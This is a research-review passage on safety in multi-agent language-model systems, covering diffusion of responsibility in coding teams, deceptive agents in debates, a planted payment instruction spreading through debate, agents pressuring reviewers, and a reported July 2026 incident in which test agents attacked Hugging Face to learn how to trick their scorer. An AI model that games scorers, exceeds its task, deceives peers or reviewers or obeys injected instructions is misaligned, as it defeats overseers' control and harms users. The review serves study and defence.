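Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. A coder might never run the complete program, or might see that it discharges dying patients and leave the problem to someone else. To check, they had a language model read the transcripts of 1,054 sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real records, discovered harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than its single agents. Some agents that found harm said another agent should deal with it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or did nothing.

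Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. Srinivasan and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this gap would remain if single-agent and team runs were alike in testing, discovering and fixing. The estimate was 3.9 points, so these three behaviours account for 20.2 of the 24.1 points, or 84 per cent.

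When the analysis accounted only for testing and discovery, a gap of 16.8 points remained. Most of the reduction came when it also accounted for attempts to fix the problem, which suggests that finding harm helped mainly when an agent then acted on it.

The 84 per cent figure does not prove that these behaviours caused the gap. The researchers controlled whether a single agent or a team did the work, but not whether the agents tested the program. In some runs the agents may have been more cautious from the start, which could have led to both more testing and a safer program. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's final score. It had to support every "yes" with a quotation, but the score could still have influenced what it looked for.

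The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the recommender. Accounting for them reduced the average gap only from 12.4 to 10.4 points, a 16 per cent drop that could be due to chance. Mythos Preview's teams never discovered any harm on this task, yet they did almost as well as its single agents, so teams can produce fairly safe work without noticing a problem. Part of the gap may come from how the agents designed the program. Shen and colleagues found that single agents usually combined a language model with hand-written safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, whereas teams mostly relied on the language model alone.

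### Which remedies worked?

The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. The manager made one of the eight coders the lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, and every coder received it. The table shows the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, averaged across the five models.

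| Arrangement | Sepsis (percentage points) | Recommender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

On the sepsis task, a lead alone brought the average team up to the level of a single agent, although it worked less well with some models. On the recommender, a lead alone made almost no difference, but the combination closed about two-thirds of the average gap. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised the proposals' scores above the single agent's.

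The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. It hardly changed how often agents tested the sepsis program or discovered harm, and the three behaviours explained only 6 per cent of its benefit. Srinivasan and colleagues think the specification made the coders more cautious about their own parts.

The effect of group chat varied by model. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it slightly with Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Shen and colleagues had already seen reviewers run the existing tests and approve the work without looking further. In one case, an agent that had built a balanced ranking method approved another agent's plan that favoured misinformation.

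Even with these remedies, safety still conflicts with cost. A program that treats everyone catches every case of sepsis but costs four times the permitted amount, so a higher safety score usually means a bigger overspend. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal. When the harm is less serious, the team's compromise might sometimes be better.

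### Diffusion of responsibility, or just doing the assigned job?

A simpler explanation for the neglect is that a coder asked to write one part of a program writes that part. This is often what we want from an agent, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that acting outside an assigned task can itself be unsafe. The single agent was assigned the whole program, so checking all of it was part of its job. The comparison therefore changes both the number of agents and what each has to do. Darley and Latané, by contrast, kept the emergency the same and changed only how many people seemed to be listening.

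Srinivasan and colleagues also tried broader instructions, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each coder was to test the system from end to end and fix any fault, whichever part it came from. This did not reliably close the sepsis gap, whereas giving much the same duty to one named coder usually did. That is the study's best evidence for diffusion of responsibility, because it suggests that narrow instructions were not the only problem and that agents neglect a duty more when they all share it.

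The result has other possible explanations. The coders worked at the same time, so one that finished early may have had no complete program to test. A named lead might also have been more willing to change another coder's work. A cleaner experiment would give one, two or eight agents the same whole task and tell each how many others had it. Another useful test would give a single agent one part of a program whose other parts were already finished. If that agent also neglected the whole program, shared responsibility could not be the reason.

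The evidence on team size is mixed. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, Shen and colleagues found ethics scores of about 0.95 out of 1 for single agents and between 0.75 and 0.85 for teams of two, four and eight, with no clear trend as the teams grew. If each additional agent weakened responsibility further, scores should have kept falling. With Opus 4.5, larger teams did score lower, but this may be because they divided the work into narrower jobs.

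Srinivasan and colleagues use "diffusion of responsibility" for agents that would prevent a harm when working alone but fail to prevent it in a team. The term fits in that sense, whichever explanation is right. Of the four mechanisms that share the name in research on people, expecting others to act fits best. Low pivotality, where one individual's action would make little difference, fits poorly because a single coder could have repaired the program. We can't tell from the transcripts whether an agent felt less responsible, or whether it felt anything.

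### Do agents make less effort in a group?

Social loafing is people's tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone. Two papers from 2026 take their titles from research on human groups, but neither shows an agent putting in less effort because others share the work.

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models a puzzle that required them to link three facts in a computer log. Every prompt contained a wrong answer, presented as a preliminary guess. Some prompts also said that one or more AI auditors would check the model's work, although no auditors were actually used.

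When models expected one auditor to correct their mistakes, their accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98 to 25 per cent. If sharing responsibility made models careless, accuracy should have fallen in the other eight combinations too.

In every prompt with two or more auditors, the auditors had all agreed on the wrong answer. With one background text, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 per cent without auditors to 23 per cent with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became less accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. GPT-5.4's accuracy was higher with five auditors, at 37 per cent, but we would expect it to be lower than with two if responsibility spread more thinly as the group grew. Its reasoning also still included much of the evidence for the right answer. This looks more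 like conformity to a false majority than loafing. To test for diffusion, Shehata and Li could have described five auditors who had not yet given an opinion.

The other paper, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), is about how much each additional agent contributes. In experiments published in 1913, Max Ringelmann found that people pulling a rope together each pulled less hard as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked for a similar decline in debates between up to 30 agents. They measured the variety of answers on a scale that equals 1 when all the agents agree and 30 when all 30 differ. On a hard multiple-choice test, variety levelled off at about 1.2.

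Those agents were copies of one model and agreed almost completely before they read one another's answers, so there is no need to assume they tried less hard. Debate had a clearer effect on mathematics problems. The measure levelled off at about 1.8 with debate, compared with about 6 when each of 30 agents only reconsidered its own answer. The extra agents added little because they repeated one another. Mixing models from different developers reduced the overlap, but changing how the agents communicated did not solve the problem.

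### Do groups of models accept more harm for a greater good?

A team might also behave less safely because discussion changes its moral judgement. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated how acceptable it was to harm someone for the benefit of others. Each model did this both alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself that discussed the dilemma for six rounds.

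All six models rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, as more acceptable in groups than alone, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a rating above any given point on the seven-point scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings of less direct harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several, did not change significantly.

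Human groups show a similar shift, and one study attributes it to groups paying more attention to consequences. The explanation for models is less clear. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing in groups to accept harming people as a means to an end. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that the models as a whole became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their table doesn't show a significant increase for any individual model.

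The groups also had six rounds of discussion, while the models working alone had none, so some of the shift may come from reconsidering the answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that reconsidering alone explained most of the accuracy gain usually credited to debate. A fairer comparison would let a single model revise its answer six times.

This shift in moral judgement doesn't easily explain the sepsis result. In the dilemmas, models judge whether it is right to harm one person so that others survive, but missing a case of sepsis saves only money. Keshmirian and colleagues measured what models call acceptable, which may differ from what the models do when they have a job to finish.

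### The Hugging Face incident

Unlike the coders in the sepsis task, who did harm by staying within their assigned jobs, a much larger group of agents went beyond theirs in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them made contact, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that some wanted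 solutions to their own tasks or access to shared resources. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigation doesn't show how many would have tried something similar alone, because it did not compare them with agents that had no contact with others. But some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to describe as loafing.

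## Can one agent turn a group of agents towards harm?

One agent can lead a group of others to a false answer or a bad decision if instructed to. In one experiment, a single agent kept repeating a false claim, and 45 per cent of the others gave it as their own answer. Newer models often resist in a debate, but are still easy to mislead when the deceptive agent has evidence they lack.

Experiments like this have firmly established that an agent can mislead others when instructed to. How easily the others give way varies greatly with the model and the task. It is much less certain whether an agent would mislead others without instructions, because researchers nearly always wrote the deceptive agent's goal into its prompt.

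### One wrong agent in a debate

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which groups of three agents debated each question for three rounds and then took a majority vote. One agent in each group was told to argue for a wrong answer and never abandon it. Unlike the scripted peers in conformity tests, it wrote its own arguments and could reply to objections. The groups' accuracy fell by 10 to almost 40 percentage points.

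Part of that fall would have happened without any persuasion, because each group had one fewer honest vote. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question independently and are correct with probability 0.7. The majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.78. If one agent is always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which has probability 0.49.

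The change between the first and last rounds measures persuasion better, because the deceptive agent was present in both. GPT-3.5 groups lost 20 to 30 points on each of four sets of questions. GPT-4o groups changed by −6 to +9 points, and their honest agents moved away from the deceptive agent's answer. Warning the honest agents about a possible deceiver helped most models.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used groups of five agents and a coordinator that read their answers and evidence before deciding. The table shows how many of the GPT-4o groups' normally correct answers became wrong.

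| Deceptive agents | All push the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

The two columns describe almost the same situation when only one agent is deceptive, so the gap between 14.8 and 7.6 per cent gives an idea of how much chance affects these figures. Even so, three deceptive agents seem to have done more damage when they worked together. Three colluding agents did much less damage with newer models, spoiling 6.9 per cent of answers with GPT-5 and 3.3 per cent (2 of 61 questions) with GPT-6 Astra.

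Liu and colleagues found that the colluders rarely convinced honest agents. In every arrangement, at most 3.3 per cent of those that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In one example, two honest agents gave up the right answer for "inconclusive" and "ambiguous", and the coordinator chose the colluders' answer. A deceptive agent may therefore only need to create doubt. When the researchers corrupted the coordinator itself, every answer that had been right became wrong.

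Debate can also spread a harmful action. In one of Liu and colleagues' office tasks, the agents were allowed only to update an address, but a file contained a planted instruction to make a payment. An agent working alone read the instruction and updated only the address. In a group of five, two agents at first recommended the payment. After one round of debate all five did, and the coordinator sent the money.

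### A false claim that spreads through a discussion

Open discussion seems to be more vulnerable than a debate with a coordinator. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss one fact for 16 rounds, and privately asked every honest agent for its answer after each round. Across six models, 0.6 per cent of the honest agents finished with the false answer when no agent was promoting it. One deceptive agent raised this to 44.8 per cent, and three raised it to 60.5 per cent.

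Knowing more facts did not reliably protect a model. Two models each knew 85 per cent of the facts in one set before the discussion, but with three deceptive agents present, one abandoned 25 per cent of the facts it had known and the other abandoned 80 per cent.

Many of Asch's subjects agreed in public with an answer they privately rejected, whereas these agents more often gave the false answer in private than in public. With three deceptive agents, the honest ones gave it privately after 51.6 per cent of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 per cent, so someone who read only the discussion would have missed most of the false answers. However, a model's private answer is not quite like a private opinion, because each agent answered with the recent discussion in its context. The repeated text itself may have swayed it, as statements with no speaker swayed small models in other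 experiments.

Honest agents then seem to have passed the claim on. An agent had a 9 per cent chance of adopting it in a given round when no other honest agent had done so, and a 66 per cent chance when five or more had. This looks like majority-following, but it could also arise because some facts are easier to doubt than others. When a fact was easy to doubt, more agents would already have adopted the claim and the rest would be more likely to adopt it, even if the agents had no influence on each other.

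### Do larger groups and longer discussions help?

Adding honest agents may do little to protect a group from a deceptive one. Huang and colleagues also paired one deceptive agent with one honest agent, and 45.6 per cent of the honest agents ended with the false answer. In groups with nine honest agents, the rate on the same questions was 39.3 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance.

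Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse such groups with a mathematical model that social scientists developed for human opinions. In a simple version, *n* honest agents start with no belief in a false claim, while one deceptive agent always asserts it with a belief of 1. In each round, an honest agent gives a weight of *γ* to its starting view and 1 − *γ* to the average view of all the other agents. The honest agents' belief *b* stops changing when

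*b* = (1 − *γ*) × ((*n* − 1)*b* + 1) / *n*,

which gives

*b* = (1 − *γ*) / (1 + *γ*(*n* − 1)).

If *γ* is zero, *b* is 1 however large the group is, so one stubborn agent eventually convinces everyone. If *γ* is 0.1, *b* settles at 0.9 with one honest agent and 0.5 with nine. If *γ* is 0.5, *b* settles at 0.1 with nine honest agents. Stubbornness therefore protects a large group well, but stubborn agents also resist good corrections. Abedini and colleagues propose that agents instead learn to give less weight to suspicious members, and report that this worked in their tests.

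Huang and colleagues' groups did worse than the simple formula predicts. If we treat their 45.6 per cent as the belief of a lone honest agent, the formula predicts about 9 per cent for nine honest agents, but the actual figure was 39.3 per cent. The formula assumes that every agent states its view with equal force, but in the discussions with three deceptive agents, honest agents that still had the right answer rejected the false claim in only 62 per cent of their turns.

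In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), the accuracy of teams with one covert saboteur fell from 56 to 31 per cent on programming tasks as team size increased from three agents to six. Large teams may coordinate badly even without a saboteur, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the sabotage became more effective.

More discussion does not reliably protect a group either. In the programming teams, accuracy fell with extra rounds, and Amayuelas and colleagues found that models which had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Extra rounds made little difference in Liu and colleagues' debates.

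### When the deceptive agent has evidence the others lack

Even fairly recent models do badly when they have to rely on a deceptive witness. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 on stories in which characters moved an object from place to place. Each of five agents saw part of the story, and together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. One of the two agents that had seen the last move was the key witness. At least three of the other four agents found the right place in 72.5 per cent of runs when the witness told the truth, but in only 14.2 per cent when it lied.

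The key witness could mislead a group even when it left before the discussion. In a version with GPT-5.5, about 31 per cent of groups found the right place after the witness gave false evidence and left, compared with 77.5 per cent (93 of 120) when it left without giving any evidence.

The honest agents were not necessarily foolish. In the most damaging kind of lie, the key witness agreed that the object had reached its true final place, then invented one more move. This account need not contradict the other witness's, so it was reasonable to believe both. The models also had little or no time to reason, which may have made them less careful.

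When Yan and colleagues added three observers who joined the discussion but had no evidence of their own, the number of groups that settled on the false place fell by 90 per cent. The groups were more likely to remain undecided, but they did not find the truth more often. Indecision would still help the safety committee, which could hold back the report until somebody tested the pressure vessel again.

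Giving every agent the original evidence may protect a group better. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 recognised every piece of misinformation in a set of news stories when it could read the complete article. When each honest agent had only part of the article and a malicious agent supplied the misinformation, 58.9 per cent of the groups' final reports contained it.

### How large must a committed minority be?

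In larger populations, a few agents that never change their behaviour can sometimes replace an established convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. The software repeatedly paired agents at random, and each agent chose a letter as a name without seeing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last few rounds but did not know it belonged to a larger population. Even so, whole populations came to use the same name.

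The researchers then started with populations that already agreed on one of two names, and added agents that always used the other. The table shows how many of these agents it took to overturn the convention. The "favoured" name is the one that populations more often chose when they started with no convention.

| Model | Population | To overturn the favoured name | To overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
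| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in 2018. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes how they added computer-controlled players to ten groups that had already agreed on a name. These players made up 15 to 35 per cent of each group and insisted on a new name. The results supported a tipping point of about 25 per cent.

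Claude's 21 per cent is close to the human figure, but the tipping point differs between models. A population's preference for one letter could matter more than the size of the committed minority. Llama 3.1, for example, abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

Critics objected that the models might have learned about such games in training, and that a model can trivially choose a name its prompt shows as successful. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that this criticism overlooks what happens to the population as a whole, including the tipping points. The wide range in the table also suggests that the models were probably not just reproducing the human result.

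These percentages may not hold for larger populations. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a model's preferences, and that these effects are not simply proportional to group size.

The game also rewards agents for matching their partners, and no name is better than another, so it makes sense for agents to switch to one that keeps coming up. Their switching is not evidence that the same minority could spread a practice that agents have reason to refuse, such as backdating test records.

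### Persuading a reviewer to approve

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a situation much closer to the safety committee. One agent asked a reviewer agent to approve something with a real fault, such as insecure code or a research report that departed from its original plan. The first agent was told to use persuasion, deception or coercion. On average, the approval rate rose by 31 percentage points with deception, 19 with persuasion and 6 with coercion.

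These figures include the effect of asking again. Agents told to influence the reviewer could continue after a refusal, but the comparison conversations ended with the reviewer's first decision. Some reviewers might have given in to repeated polite requests alone. Repetition is unlikely to explain deception's clear advantage over persuasion, because agents using either method could keep trying. Some agents threatened to harm a named person, but reviewers never gave the threats as their reason for approving.

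Agents can also mislead others by seeming helpful. *Colosseum* (2026) tested colluding agents that tried to persuade others by presenting a poor choice as good for them, claiming authority or offering to trade favours. Posing as helpful worked most consistently. This fits the small effect of rank in other experiments, and suggests that the director's agent would do better to give the safety committee a convenient false explanation than to invoke its position.

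### Do agents mislead one another without instructions?

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents shared the work of keeping a common resource clean. A single deceptive agent usually earned more than the cooperative agents it joined, while a single cooperative agent did badly among defectors. When the agents could talk, the total payoff of a group with one deceptive and three cooperative agents rose from 10.2 to 11.3, so communication left more for the free-rider to take. The researchers assigned the agents their personalities, whereas psychologists measure Machiavellian traits that people already have. The results therefore show what an agent can do in a manipulative role, but not whether it would choose that role.

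Agents told to behave ethically provide better evidence of inclination. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reports tests of seven models under several kinds of pressure. With an ethical prompt, the rate of persistent deception, in which agents stood by a misleading report when questioned, was 7 per cent for single agents and 37 per cent for teams. With a ruthless prompt, the rates were 60 and 83 per cent. Instructions had a large effect, but many teams deceived even when told to behave ethically. These results concern misleading reports on the teams' work, not one agent manipulating its colleagues.

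Models also break promises to other agents. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents publicly announced what they would do in a game and then often did something more profitable. Most of the models usually did not recognise that they were breaking a promise, which looks more like carelessness than a plan to exploit anyone. Overall lying rates differed by less than 3.3 percentage points between groups of three and groups of five, so there was no sign that larger groups made agents more dishonest.

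In the two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, unsafe practices and defamatory claims spread between agents. Because people started most of the agents' activity, this is better evidence that agents are susceptible to harmful influence than that they initiate it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence that agents will join group misconduct that nobody assigned to them, but agents can join an attack without manipulating others into it.

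### Do agents object or report misconduct?

Some agents do resist. Shapira and colleagues also describe an agent that rejected an attempt at manipulation, and agents that coordinated with one another over a suspicious request. In the discussions that Huang and colleagues studied, only 2.3 per cent of the agents that publicly corrected the false claim gave the false answer after the round, compared with 39.7 per cent of those that had known the truth but endorsed the claim. Speaking up may have helped agents stick to the correct answer, or those that spoke up may already have been the least likely to switch.

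If the rest of the team ignores an objection, as happened in some of the simulated consultancies, the objecting agent could report the problem to someone outside the team. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that AI agents should be able to do this, but only under rules. Their proposed system would accept reports through authorised channels, check them against the evidence, and normally send them to an internal compliance office before a regulator. It would also guard against false reports, since a manipulator could otherwise forge a test log and lead a conscientious agent to accuse an innocent engineer.
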